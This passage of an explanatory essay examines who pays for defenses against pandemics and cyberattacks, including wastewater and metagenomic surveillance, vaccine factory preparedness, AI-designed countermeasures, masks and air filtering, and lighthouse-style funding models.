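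ProMED reported early signs of SARS in 2003 and later of COVID-19, but it was short of money, and its owner complained that others were copying and reselling its reports. In July 2023, ProMED announced plans to charge for subscriptions and limit free access to the last 30 days of its archive. Many of the experts who wrote and checked the reports, for small and often late payments, stopped work in protest against the plan and the lack of consultation. The reports cost almost nothing to copy, but producing them took scarce expert time, which some of the experts gave because the service was open to everyone.

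### Public money in 2026

Governments pay for most routine surveillance. The American wastewater system covers about 1,300 sites and 144 million people, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). The federal government built it with more than $500 million in COVID-19 relief, spent between 2021 and 2024. Congress hasn't given it a permanent budget, and by May 2026 the government was running it on unspent money from earlier years, as the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reports.

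Health organisations asked Congress for at least $120 million a year to keep the system going, or about 83 cents for each person it covers. The Washington Examiner cites an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that the system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic like COVID-19. If so, $120 million a year would be worth spending even if such a pandemic came only once in 1,800 years. If the estimate is ten times too high, the spending would still be worthwhile if one came every 180 years. The estimate depends on officials acting on the system's findings.

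The uncertainty has already led to some missing data. CDC awarded a new testing contract to Verily on September 28, 2026, after the old one had expired, and warned in *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) of a gap at about 200 sites while testing restarted. COVID-19 cases were rising in the Northeast at the time (Ladyzhets, *National COVID-19 trends, September 29*, 2026).

States could pay for their own monitoring, since they benefit from knowing what is spreading in their cities. The Sick Times asked 14 state health departments about their programmes, and most of the eight that replied said all their funding came from CDC. Most expected it to last until at least 2027, and Ohio had enough until July 2029. States' interest varies widely, though. California has 80 sites that report to CDC, while Louisiana and Mississippi each have fewer than five. Some states may be waiting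 for others to pay, but a state also has little reason to spend its own money while federal grants cover the full cost.

Very little of the American money goes to metagenomics. IFP says that CDC's funding is restricted to tests for specific pathogens, although the agency already collects thousands of samples a week that it could sequence. According to AAMC, which represents American medical schools, CDC's programme for sequencing pathogens has a budget of $43 million, and the agency thinks it may need $175 million a year. The White House's budget request for 2027 includes a new programme called Biothreat Radar, with metagenomic testing at ports of entry (described in CDC's budget justification). If Congress funds it, it would be the first large American programme designed to find unknown pathogens.

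Britain has concentrated on hospital patients. England ended its national COVID-19 wastewater programme in 2022, while Scotland kept testing. In 2024 the government announced that it would extend a metagenomic service for patients with severe respiratory infections to as many as 30 National Health Service sites, using machines from the British company Oxford Nanopore. A doctor can have a result within hours and choose the right drug sooner, and the same result can alert public health officials to a new pathogen. The hospital has a reason to pay for the test because it helps the patient, so the warning adds almost no cost. However, this only works for diseases that make people ill enough to go to hospital, so it would miss the slow, silent kind of virus that the NAO worries about.

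Other governments are building their own systems. Australia tests wastewater at selected sites across the country, according to the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *National Wastewater Surveillance Program* (2026). Denmark's Statens Serum Institut coordinates a project to standardise wastewater testing in 26 European countries as they prepare for new EU rules.

The World Health Organization (WHO) opened a hub for pandemic intelligence in Berlin in 2021, with an initial $100 million from Germany. The hub helps countries share data and runs software that scans public sources for signs of an outbreak. Any country's health officials can benefit from it, so Germany paid for a public good that mostly serves people elsewhere. The WHO now has less money because the United States, for many years its largest donor, left in January 2026.

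### What philanthropy pays for

Donors have paid for much of the early work on metagenomic detection. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave the NAO $3 million to expand its wastewater sequencing for one year. Open Philanthropy, the Wellcome Trust and the Musk Foundation funded Grimm and colleagues' cost study.

The CASPER network, which this money supports, now produces most of the world's public metagenomic data from wastewater, according to SecureBio. Others can use the data to test their own software. Donors can also fund methods that a health agency would consider too uncertain. But $3 million is only 3% of what IFP thinks a national system would cost each year, and a one-year grant can't support a system that has to run indefinitely. In March 2026, SecureBio was still raising money to make its warnings faster.

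### Why countries may not want to look

A pathogen can spread from anywhere, so a gap in one country's surveillance puts every other country at risk. The countries with the largest gaps often have the least money. They may also have a reason not to close those gaps, because a country that reports an outbreak can suffer for it.

In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and announced it within days. Britain, the United States and many other countries promptly restricted travel from southern Africa, which punished the countries that had found and reported the variant. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so it was already in Europe when the restrictions began.

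International rules require a country to tell the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. The WHO can advise other countries not to ban travel or trade but can't stop them from doing so. It also has little power to punish a government that fails to report.

Suppose a country finds a new virus. Reporting it would bring early help from abroad worth $200 million, but also travel and trade bans that would cost the country $500 million. The warning would be worth $10 billion to the rest of the world. If the country can hide the outbreak, it saves $300 million by staying silent, while the rest of the world loses $10 billion.

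Surveillance elsewhere can change that calculation. If there is a chance $p$ that another country will soon find the virus in arriving travellers and impose the same bans anyway, reporting adds only $500(1-p)$ million to the expected cost of bans. That is less than the $200 million benefit if $p$ is above 60%. So an airport programme in one country can make other countries more willing to report outbreaks, even when it doesn't find the virus first.

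A government can also avoid losses from reporting a pathogen by not testing for it. In the example, a country that expects to lose $300 million by reporting might refuse even a free sequencing laboratory, because results from a foreign-funded laboratory would be hard to hide. A promise to compensate countries for bans might persuade it to test, and $300 million is far less than the $10 billion the warning is worth. But it would be hard to get the countries that benefit to pay, since each would prefer that the others did.

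### Could a few rich countries pay for most of it?

Some rich countries have so much to lose in a pandemic that it could make sense for them to pay for detection without help from others. IFP estimates that its $100 million system could prevent hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If it saved the United States $200 billion in a pandemic that comes once a century, it would be worth $2 billion a year, or 20 times its cost, even if no other country contributed. Airport testing also collects information about places with no surveillance of their own, without needing their governments' permission. Once a rich country publishes its data, everyone else gets the warning for free.

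If a system would repay its cost 20 times over at home, Congress has a reason to fund it whatever other countries do, so slow progress in the United States is harder to blame on free-riding between countries. More likely, politicians undervalue a defense against a rare event because voters rarely notice when an outbreak is prevented. Hotels also undervalued such a defense when they turned down pandemic insurance.

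But rich countries would still leave gaps. Suppose a testing site in a poor country costs $1 million a year and is worth $600,000 to the United States, $500,000 to the European Union and $900,000 to everyone else. The site is worth twice its cost, yet neither the United States nor the EU would pay for it alone. They could split the cost so that both benefit, so an agreement between two funders would be enough. An agreement would be harder to reach if the site were instead worth $100,000 to each of 20 countries.

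Airport testing can't replace those sites, because it finds a virus only after infected people have started to travel, when it may be too late to contain the outbreak where it began. It also works poorly for places with few international flights. A rich country that wants the earliest warning therefore has to pay for testing abroad, and the American budget for this isn't growing. CDC's global health programmes received $693 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as the year before, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 Labor Health and Human Services*. Only part of that money pays for detecting outbreaks.

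## Who would build vaccines and drugs before an outbreak?

A warning about a new virus is much more useful if people already have some protection against it. Health agencies use "countermeasure" to mean any vaccine, drug, test or piece of protective equipment that helps against a disease. Countermeasures are easier to sell than warnings because a company can withhold a dose until somebody pays. But to respond quickly, a country needs three goods besides doses.

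| Good | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dose | Private good, with spillovers | One person uses it up, but people who don't catch the disease can't pass it on |
| A design for a vaccine or drug | Club good under a patent, public good once the patent expires | Any number of factories can use it at once |
| Spare factory capacity | Private good | A production line makes one vaccine at a time, and its owner can reserve it for whoever pays |
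| Readiness | Public good | The ability to end an outbreak quickly lowers the risk even for people who paid nothing towards it |

Few buyers compete for spare production capacity in ordinary years, but in a pandemic every country wants the same production lines. Many factories can't switch because they are making other products people need. Very few plants that made childhood vaccines switched to COVID-19 vaccines, according to *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023).

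Readiness comes from having the designs, factories and staff in place. It has value even without an outbreak, just as a fire station makes a town safer in a year without fires. It may also discourage a deliberate attack, because a virus does less damage if a vaccine is available within months.

### Why a company might not make a vaccine it could sell

The following example uses invented figures. A company can spend $500 million to develop a vaccine against one virus and build a production line for it. Each year the virus has a 2% chance of causing a major outbreak, and the vaccine has a 50% chance of working. If the outbreak comes and the vaccine works, the company will sell 200 million courses (a course is all the doses one person needs) at $20 each. A course costs $5 to make. The company's expected profit in today's money is

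$$s\,\frac{p}{p+r}\,N(P-c)-K$$

where $s$ is the chance that the vaccine works, $p$ the yearly chance of an outbreak, $r$ the 8% return the company wants on its money, $N$ the number of courses, $P$ the price, $c$ the production cost and $K$ the initial investment. The fraction $p/(p+r)$ is 0.2 here. It shrinks the value of the sales because the outbreak may be decades away. The company would therefore spend $500 million to earn an expected $300 million.

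| Situation | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| 2% yearly chance of an outbreak, price of $20 | –$200 million |
| Outbreak certain next year, price of $20 | $890 million |
| 2% yearly chance, price of $100 | $1.4 billion |
| 2% yearly chance, price of $200 | $3.4 billion |

In this example, the vaccine is worth $100 to each person who takes it. A price of $200 adds $100 for the infections that person would otherwise have caused in others. The vaccine is therefore worth $3.4 billion more to society than it costs, but the company won't make it.

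Patent expiry, which the example leaves out, makes the company's position worse. There is a 67% chance that no outbreak comes during a 20-year patent, and after that competitors can copy the design.

Governments have a good reason to keep prices low once an outbreak starts, because a high price would leave some people unprotected. But companies know this in advance, so low prices in one pandemic discourage investment before the next. The usual remedy is for governments to commit to buying the product.

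A company can also improve its odds of making sales by preparing for many viruses at once. Suppose the same $500 million bought a general-purpose production line and a method for adapting one vaccine to any of ten viruses, each with its own 2% chance of an outbreak. The chance of at least one outbreak would be 18% a year, and the company would expect to make about $540 million. Companies therefore have much more reason to invest in flexible technology than in a vaccine for one rare disease.

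### The Bundibugyo outbreak

A vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire ebolavirus, would have had almost no customers. Scientists identified the virus in Uganda in 2007, and its first two outbreaks, that year and in 2012, involved only about 200 cases in total.

In 2026 it caused the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths by September 13, with no licensed vaccine. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, pays for vaccine development with money from governments and foundations.

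CEPI is now backing five candidate vaccines. The fifth, from the Egyptian company Minapharm, will receive up to $16.5 million to finish laboratory and animal work and run a first small trial in people, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). Spending the same amount on each of the five several years earlier would have cost $82.5 million. The early trials could then have been finished before the outbreak began, although some candidates might have failed.

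The candidates built on existing technology. Minapharm's candidate uses a modified smallpox-type virus to carry the vaccine, and a licensed vaccine against smallpox and mpox already uses a similar technology. This kind of flexible technology made the company in the example profitable. It shortens the work after an outbreak starts, but each new vaccine still needs its own trials.

The history of the Zaire ebolavirus vaccine shows that a design achieves little alone. Canadian government scientists and their colleagues reported in 2005 that an experimental vaccine had protected monkeys. The large trial that showed it worked in people didn't begin until 2015, when an epidemic in West Africa had already killed about 10,000 people.

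### What faster vaccination was worth

During COVID-19, vaccines were worth far more than they earned. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimated the value of having enough factories and distribution systems to vaccinate a given number of people a year. They assumed that half of this capacity was available from January 2021 and the rest from April, and that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month. They reached that figure by doubling the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output to allow for damage to health and education.

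| Courses the world can make per year | Total benefit over two years | Benefit of the last billion, per course of yearly capacity | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | $10,500 | 66 |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | $4,500 | 34 |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | $2,400 | 23 |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | $1,400 | 18 |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | $900 | 14 |

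At Castillo and colleagues' baseline of 3 billion courses a year, the average benefit was $5,800 per course of yearly capacity. Vaccine makers were charging governments $6 to $40 per course.

The $5,800 figure is the value of the capacity to make one course every year, and that capacity produces more than one course in two years. Vaccinating 70% of the world takes about 5.5 billion courses, so the benefit per course given was nearer $3,200. The $5,800 figure is also an average, and the first courses are worth the most because they go to old people and health workers.

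Whether to build more factories depends on the value of the extra ones. Castillo and colleagues estimated that another billion courses of yearly capacity would be worth $989 per course if ready by April 2021 and $576 if ready by July. Counting only lost output halves these figures, but the lower one, $288, is still about seven times the highest price.

Extra factories would mostly have let companies sell the same vaccines sooner. In the estimates, the world buys enough to vaccinate 70% of people however many factories there are. If a government has ordered 100 million courses at a fixed price, a company can fill the order in six months from two factories or in a year from one. It earns the same either way, so it has a reason to build only one. Companies have some reason to hurry, since a slow one may lose orders to a rival. But a company can't expect to earn close to $576 for each extra course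 of capacity. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay for capacity directly instead of only ordering doses.

Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine brought in about $37 billion in 2021. That shows that private companies will produce vaccines on a large scale once a disease has arrived and governments are placing orders. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so before an outbreak.

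### What it would cost to prepare

Glennerster and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on the COVID-19 estimates, asked whether building vaccine factories before the next pandemic would be worthwhile. Their plan would let the world vaccinate 70% of its people within six months of a vaccine's approval, about seven months sooner than without preparation. It would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year after that.

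The $60 billion buys enough capacity for 24 billion courses a year, three times the world's population. A third of that capacity is for mRNA vaccines, at $1.50 per course of yearly capacity, and the rest is for other types, at $3. The world needs so much because it has to make vaccines quickly and because nobody knows in advance which ones will work. In the model, only 30% of the capacity for each type starts out making a successful vaccine. Another 40% can switch to one after two to six months, and the rest is useless in that pandemic.

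Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the plan would produce $504 billion more in net benefits than waiting for the pandemic and then building as fast as possible. They give its extra cost as $27 billion in one place and $35 billion in another, but only the $35 billion figure is consistent with the $504 billion estimate. The extra cost is lower than the initial $60 billion because building early saves money during the pandemic, when everyone is competing for the same equipment. Glennerster and colleagues also assume that the factories can recover 70% of their cost by making routine vaccines in the meantime.

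| Change in assumptions | Net gain from preparing |
|---|---|
| None | $504 billion |
| Pandemics are half as likely | $293 billion |
| Pandemics are twice as likely | $749 billion |
| Vaccines can prevent 30% of the remaining harm instead of 50% | $288 billion |
| 40% of capacity starts out making a successful vaccine instead of 30% | $563 billion |

Glennerster and colleagues estimate that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 has about a 1% chance of starting in any year. They put expected losses from pandemics at $712 billion a year, 73% of it from deaths, which they value at $1.3 million each. Because these losses are so large, the plan would stop being worthwhile only if pandemics were at least 20 times less likely than they assume.

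The model's estimates of how often pandemics happen are based on past epidemics. If AI makes it easier to create a dangerous virus, those estimates will be too low and the case for preparing will be stronger. But the model also assumes that the reserve factories would work. During COVID-19, the American company Emergent BioSolutions held reserve contracts but failed to deliver Johnson & Johnson vaccine because of contamination. A government may not find out until an emergency whether the reserve capacity it pays for works. Using the factories to make other vaccines between pandemics would help keep them working.

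When one country prepares, others benefit because it competes less for supplies during the pandemic and can share its factories once it has vaccinated its own people. Each country therefore has some reason to wait for others to act. But if nobody prepares, competition for supplies will be fierce, which makes preparing alone more attractive. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone and Brazil $15 billion.

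If the United States paid a share of the plan proportional to its population, it would spend about $2.5 billion at first and $210 million a year. As with outbreak detection, the gain is so much larger than the cost that free-riding between countries can't be the main reason the United States hasn't acted. By 2022 the owners of some mRNA vaccine factories were reportedly closing them because demand for COVID-19 vaccines had fallen.

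### How much of the cost can AI reach?

AI is making vaccines and drugs much cheaper to design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence that the proteins bound to five targets. Many antibody drugs work by binding to a virus and blocking its entry into cells. In June, Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* described the first test in people of a vaccine designed entirely by AI. The vaccine came from the University of Cambridge.

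Binding is only the first requirement for a drug. The protein also has to stop the infection, remain stable in the body, cause no serious side effects and be practical to manufacture. Developers still need animal tests and human trials to find out.

*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016), by Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen, gives the best-known estimate of how much each stage costs. Using data from ten drug companies, it found that the average approved drug cost $1.4 billion, including spending on failures. About $430 million of that, or 31%, went on work before human trials. Including the cost of tying up money for years raises the share to 43%, because the money spent before trials is tied up longest. Some critics think the total is too high, but only the share matters here.

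If AI made design free, it would save less than 31% of the cash cost, because the work before human trials also includes animal and safety tests. If the world developed 20 vaccines in advance at $1.4 billion each and built the manufacturing capacity that Glennerster and colleagues recommend, the initial bill would be $88 billion. All the work before human trials would account for only $8.6 billion of that, or about 10%.

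This changes the company's decision very little. If $50 million of the $500 million investment in the earlier example went to design, free design would cut the expected loss from $200 million to $150 million, and the company still wouldn't make the vaccine.

AI could save much more by choosing designs that work. Glennerster and colleagues cite a 70% failure rate for vaccines in clinical trials over the past two decades, so developers start trials of more than three vaccines for each one that succeeds. If AI doubled the success rate from 30% to 60%, the cost of trials per approved vaccine would roughly halve. This would save about as much as eliminating all the early work. Fewer factories would also sit idle because they were set up for the wrong vaccine. In the table above, raising the useful share of capacity from 30% to 40% adds $59 billion to the net gain. The success rate depends partly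 on biology that AI can't yet predict well, so a doubling may be optimistic.

Software can also help with trials. CEPI is spending $3.9 million on three projects that will forecast the spread of Bundibugyo virus, partly to help researchers plan vaccine trials. A trial needs enough cases to show whether a vaccine works, so starting one where the virus is about to spread could save weeks. AI may make factories more productive too. But volunteers' immune systems still need time to respond, and manufacturers still have to fill and ship billions of vials.

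If design becomes cheap, there could therefore be many more promising candidates than the world can afford to test, much as cheap bug-finding gave open-source maintainers more reports than they could review. The candidates would still be useful. If AI can design a good vaccine within days of an outbreak, governments can wait to see which virus appears and meanwhile spend their money on factories and trial networks that work for any virus.

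### Who pays the biodefense companies

Investors are funding companies that use AI to design countermeasures, even though it isn't clear who will buy the products. Red Queen Bio, which grew out of the biotechnology company HelixNano, plans to identify biological threats that AI could create and to prepare countermeasures in advance (TechInformed, *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*). By September 2026, it had raised $36 million and was designing antibodies against bird flu (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI*).

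OpenAI led the first round of that funding. It had already invested in Valthos, a New York company that makes biosecurity software, and The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) describes both investments as part of an effort to contain the risks of AI. OpenAI has an unusual reason to pay, because its own products may help someone cause an outbreak. Most of the harm would fall on other people, but an attack involving its models would also be very bad for its business.

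Valthos may find paying customers more easily than Red Queen Bio. It can license the same software to many buyers, who can use it every day, whereas an antibody against bird flu has few buyers until bird flu spreads between people. The most obvious customer for the antibody is a government buying for its stockpile.

The money invested so far is also small compared with the cost of finishing a drug. In September 2026 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds countermeasures for the US government, promised Scynexis up to $214 million to take one antifungal drug to an application for approval, according to The Biotech Times' *SCYNEXIS wins $214m BARDA contract to develop SCY-247 antifungal* (2026). That maximum is about six times the total Red Queen Bio has raised. Hospitals treat fungal infections every day, so this drug has a market even without an outbreak.

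The American military is becoming a bigger customer. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, awarded a contract for countermeasure technologies to Flagship Pioneering (2026), a firm that starts biotechnology companies. The department's *Interagency Agreement* with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets it spend NIH money on drugs, tests and protective equipment against pandemic flu, biological weapons and new diseases.

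That list includes no vaccines. In August 2025 the US health department also announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The government still pays for countermeasures, but it has withdrawn some of its support for a technology that Glennerster and colleagues consider especially easy to scale up.

CEPI funds vaccines that countries everywhere could use, and no single country has enough reason to pay for all of this work. Besides its work on Bundibugyo virus, CEPI is paying the Indian company Immunoscript up to $8.9 million to test an RNA vaccine technology that doesn't need a freezer, according to its *India ramps up Disease X preparedness with $8.9 million funding boost* (2026). The European Union is also funding vaccine design through PREPAIR-VAC (2026), a four-year project that uses AI to prepare for new animal viruses that could infect people.

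In September 2026, Norway pledged $106 million to CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031, and Britain pledged up to $134 million (CEPI 2026). That is about $19 per person in Norway and up to about $2 in Britain. If countries only considered their own benefit, the largest ones would pay and Norway, with less than 0.1% of the world's population, would free-ride. Norway evidently has other motives, such as helping poorer countries or gaining influence. CEPI can't count on every country to share these motives, and it is still seeking another $2.5 billion.

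Even if CEPI raises all of that, it will have about $500 million a year, a tenth of the yearly upkeep in Glennerster and colleagues' plan. The two budgets pay for different things, since CEPI mostly funds research and early trials, but the comparison suggests a bigger gap in factories than in designs.

### Masks and clean air

Masks, air filters and germicidal lamps involve little AI, but they compete with AI-designed drugs for the same budgets. They also work against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet, and an owner can buy protection for a single building.

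A vaccine against a future virus earns nothing until that virus appears, but air filters pay for themselves every winter. Suppose an office has 100 workers who each miss three days a year because of colds, flu and COVID-19, and each missed day costs the employer $300. Filters that prevented a tenth of those absences would save $9,000 a year. An employer who could run them for $5,000 a year would buy them even without considering pandemics.

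Clean air in a building is a club good, because one person breathing it leaves no less for the others and the owner decides who comes in. Owners have the most reason to pay for it when the same people stay in the building all day and the owner bears the cost of their illness. A shop has less reason, because a customer who catches flu there will probably never know where it came from. A school also has less reason, because it bears little of the cost when pupils infect their parents.

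Germicidal lamps use ultraviolet light to disable viruses in the air. Manufacturers can easily sell the lamps, but not evidence of how well they work. If one manufacturer paid for a large trial in real buildings, the results would also help competitors sell lamps that use the same kind of light. Each manufacturer therefore has a reason to let another pay for the trial, so a government or donor may have to fund it even if building owners would be willing to buy the lamps afterwards.

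A mask is a private good that also protects the people near the wearer. A reusable respirator, a tight-fitting mask with replaceable filters, costs roughly $30. If it lasts ten years and a pandemic like COVID-19 has a 1% chance of starting each year, there is about a 10% chance that the owner will need it. Buying one makes sense for anyone who would value it at more than $300 in a pandemic. Many people probably would, so the fact that few households own one has more to do with ignoring the risk than with free-riding.

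Hospitals have a stronger reason to keep masks, but they bought too few before 2020. In March of that year, American health officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe year-long pandemic. The government had handed out tens of millions during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't replaced them. After that pandemic, hospitals went back to cheaper imported masks, which saved them money until the imports stopped arriving. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas company that had expanded to meet demand in 2009, laid off workers as hospitals switched back to imports.

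Anyone who buys masks before a pandemic leaves more for others once it starts, so stockpiles have the same kind of spillover as vaccine factories. Respirators for all 340 million Americans would cost about $10 billion, not including storage and replacement filters. Supplying 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. A power company would have some reason to buy respirators for its own staff, since it loses revenue if too many of them fall ill to keep the power running. But its customers would lose far more from a blackout than it would.

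## Can a defense that helps everyone be paid for without taxes?

One way to fund a public good without taxes is to attach it to something that sells. For example, a power company that buys respirators for its staff could add the cost to its customers' bills. The customers would then pay for protection against a pandemic blackout, which nobody could have sold to them separately. Whether this works depends on laws and business arrangements as well as technology.

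### The lighthouse

Economists from John Stuart Mill to Samuelson used the lighthouse as an example of a service that governments have to provide, because a keeper can't hide the light from ships that don't pay. In *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974), Ronald Coase reported that private builders had put up 34 of the 46 lighthouses that stood in England and Wales in 1820. The Crown gave them the right to charge "light dues", which were collected in port, so captains couldn't unload cargo without paying.

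Later writers disputed how private this was. David Van Zandt noted in 1993 that the state granted the builders' monopolies, fixed the dues and helped to collect them. Shipowners also had to pay whether or not they wanted the light, which makes the dues look more like a tax on shipping. Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso replied in 2018 with the case of a lightship that anchored in the Thames estuary in 1731. It made a profit without the government helping to collect payments, until the public lighthouse authority crowded out private lightships. The case shows that some shipowners would pay without compulsion, though one ship on a busy route into London is weak evidence about a whole coastline.

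Light dues raised money because ships had few ways to avoid them. If one harbour had charged for lights and its neighbour hadn't, captains could have steered by the first harbour's lights and unloaded at the second. So tying works best when the seller has few competitors or when they all have to add the same charge.

Cybersecurity also relies on a mix of arrangements. *Mapping the cybersecurity institutional landscape* (Kuerbis and Badiei, 2017) finds that markets and voluntary networks of specialists provide much of it, while governments and other central authorities have a more limited role. Central efforts to secure internet identifiers struggled because customers didn't demand that security. Efforts to shut down botnets (networks of hijacked computers) worked under several arrangements.

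### A warning list funded by advertising

Google's Safe Browsing is like a lighthouse. It is a list of websites that steal passwords or spread malicious software, and Google uses machine learning to find many of them. Google's browser, Chrome, warns people before they open a listed page, and so do its competitors Firefox and Safari.

Google can afford to help its competitors' users because it earns money from those users too. It pays the makers of Firefox and Safari to use its search engine by default, then sells advertising next to the results. Users are worth less to advertisers if they are afraid to click on links.

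However, Google limits the free version of the list to non-commercial use and sells a similar service, Web Risk, to businesses. Much the same information is therefore close to a public good for someone browsing at home and a club good for a company that builds it into a product. The difference comes from Google's licence, since the technology would allow either arrangement.

Tying doesn't ensure that a company supplies enough defense. If Google gains 5 cents from every dollar that safer browsing is worth to the public, it will stop spending when another dollar would still bring the public $20 of benefit. It also has little reason to protect a water utility's pumps, because it earns no advertising revenue there.

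Outbreak detection could be funded by a charge similar to port dues. IFP's plan to swab arriving passengers at 20 American airports would cost $44 million a year. If 100 million passengers a year landed there from abroad, a charge of 44 cents each would cover it. Air travellers in the United States already pay a security fee of $5.60 for each one-way trip. Passengers couldn't avoid the charge by switching airlines, so it would raise the money reliably, but it would effectively be a tax.

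### What happens when members can leave

When a defense can't conveniently be tied to something else, its users could agree to share the cost. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, prove that no payment scheme can guarantee three properties together in every network. The scheme should be efficient, meaning that everyone makes the effort that is best for the group. It should also be voluntary, meaning that no member would do better by leaving, and its budget should balance, so that payments from some members cover the rewards to others. The paper calls these payments "taxes", but unlike real taxpayers, members can refuse to take part.

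One of their counterexamples is a network with a hub and several branches, such as a software supplier and its customers. The hub's effort protects everyone, while a branch's effort protects only that branch and the hub. Suppose there are ten branches and, as in the earlier 100-firm example, each firm has $10 million at stake and each $1 million of effort removes 63% of the remaining risk.

Without an agreement, the hub spends $2.3 million and reduces everyone's risk to 10%. The best outcome for the group is for the hub to spend $4.7 million and reduce the risk to 0.9%. The extra spending would reduce the hub's own losses too, but the hub would still need about $1.5 million from the branches to make it worthwhile. The branches would come out well ahead if they paid this, because the extra effort is worth $9.1 million to them.

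But each branch compares staying with leaving. If one branch leaves, the hub and the other nine branches still want to reduce the risk to 1%. The branch that left gets the same protection, so its expected loss rises only from $91,000 to $100,000, and it will pay at most about $9,000 to stay. The ten branches together will pay at most $91,000, which leaves the scheme $1.4 million short.

If the hub could exclude branches that didn't pay, each branch would pay up to $909,000, and the problem would disappear. The branches could also agree to cancel the deal if any branch left. But once a branch had left, the others would still gain by going ahead without it, so they would need a binding contract to make the threat believable.

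Naghizadeh and Liu examine two well-known schemes. One keeps everyone in but can run a deficit, while the other balances its budget but can lose members. Each sometimes achieves both full participation and a balanced budget. In their version of the weakest-link model, for example, a balanced, voluntary scheme can work for a small group but not for a large one. Members are also more willing to stay if leaving would force them to spend heavily on their own protection. In some of their simulations, however, the schemes came closer to working as firms depended less on one another, which is also when firms gain least from cooperating.

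A donor could supply the hub's missing $1.4 million, which would reduce the firms' combined spending and losses by $7.6 million. A government could instead make each branch pay $150,000, and each would still be about $760,000 better off.

### Governments can get it wrong too

Compulsory payments stop anyone from opting out, but somebody still has to decide what to buy. The economist Christopher Coyne and colleagues at the Mercatus Center, a pro-market research centre, argue that economists too readily trust governments to make this choice. *Economists Have No Defense* examined 50 undergraduate textbooks and found that they overwhelmingly present national defense as a public good and rarely mention that governments may provide it badly.

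*Lobotomizing the Defense Brain* questions five assumptions behind the textbook view: that only a national government can provide defense, that this defense always does good, that the government can choose the right amount and quality, that its spending doesn't affect private business, and that its defense work doesn't affect politics at home.

A government's security work can harm the public, as it did in the WannaCry attack of 2017. The US National Security Agency had found the Windows flaw that WannaCry used and kept it secret in order to break into other people's computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code in April, and WannaCry used it to spread in May. More money for the agency wouldn't necessarily have made the public safer, because its staff could have spent it on finding flaws and keeping them secret.

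Governments have also supplied the wrong amount of other defenses, but usually too little. The United States let its stock of masks run down and stopped funding the MS-ISAC. These cases support Coyne's doubts about governments, but they don't show that markets would do better, since most of the MS-ISAC's members left when they had to pay.

The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo (2019) wants governments to do more for robustness in cybersecurity, even though companies can sell it. A robust system keeps behaving as expected when it receives faulty inputs or something goes wrong inside it. Taddeo calls robustness a club good because people have to pay for a well-made product to get it. Makers of cheap connected devices often sacrifice robustness to keep prices down.

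Taddeo argues that society should manage robustness as a public good, so that everybody can get devices that are secure enough for their purpose. The public sector would pay for some of the work, such as setting standards and testing products. This is a judgement about what people need, and Taddeo says that robustness isn't a public good by nature. It is a bit like deciding that everyone should have clean water, although a company could sell it only to those who pay.

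Much of this kind of defense can be paid for without taxes. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, will require manufacturers to fix flaws in connected products for years after selling them. Suppose this adds $3 to the cost of a $30 camera. Buyers will pay most of the $3, and no manufacturer will be able to undercut the others by skipping the work. People who don't buy the cameras will benefit too, because hijacked devices can be used to attack services they rely on. In 2016, attackers used hijacked cameras and other devices to make Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. The main drawback is that some people who could only just afford the $30 camera will go without.

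Taddeo doesn't want to treat detecting attacks or responding to them as public goods. Detection can mean monitoring everything people do on a device, even how they move the mouse, and calling it a public good could make surveillance easier to justify. Response can include hacking the attacker back, which could escalate a conflict. Coyne has a similar concern about domestic politics, so the two disagree less than their starting points suggest. But Taddeo objects mostly to collecting data about users, so the objection applies much less to publishing a list of attackers' servers, which reveals little about anyone else.

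### What AI companies and their foundations give

Donors can fill gaps like the one the hub and its branches face, and the AI boom has created some very rich ones. The largest is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its tax filing valued its stake in the company at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

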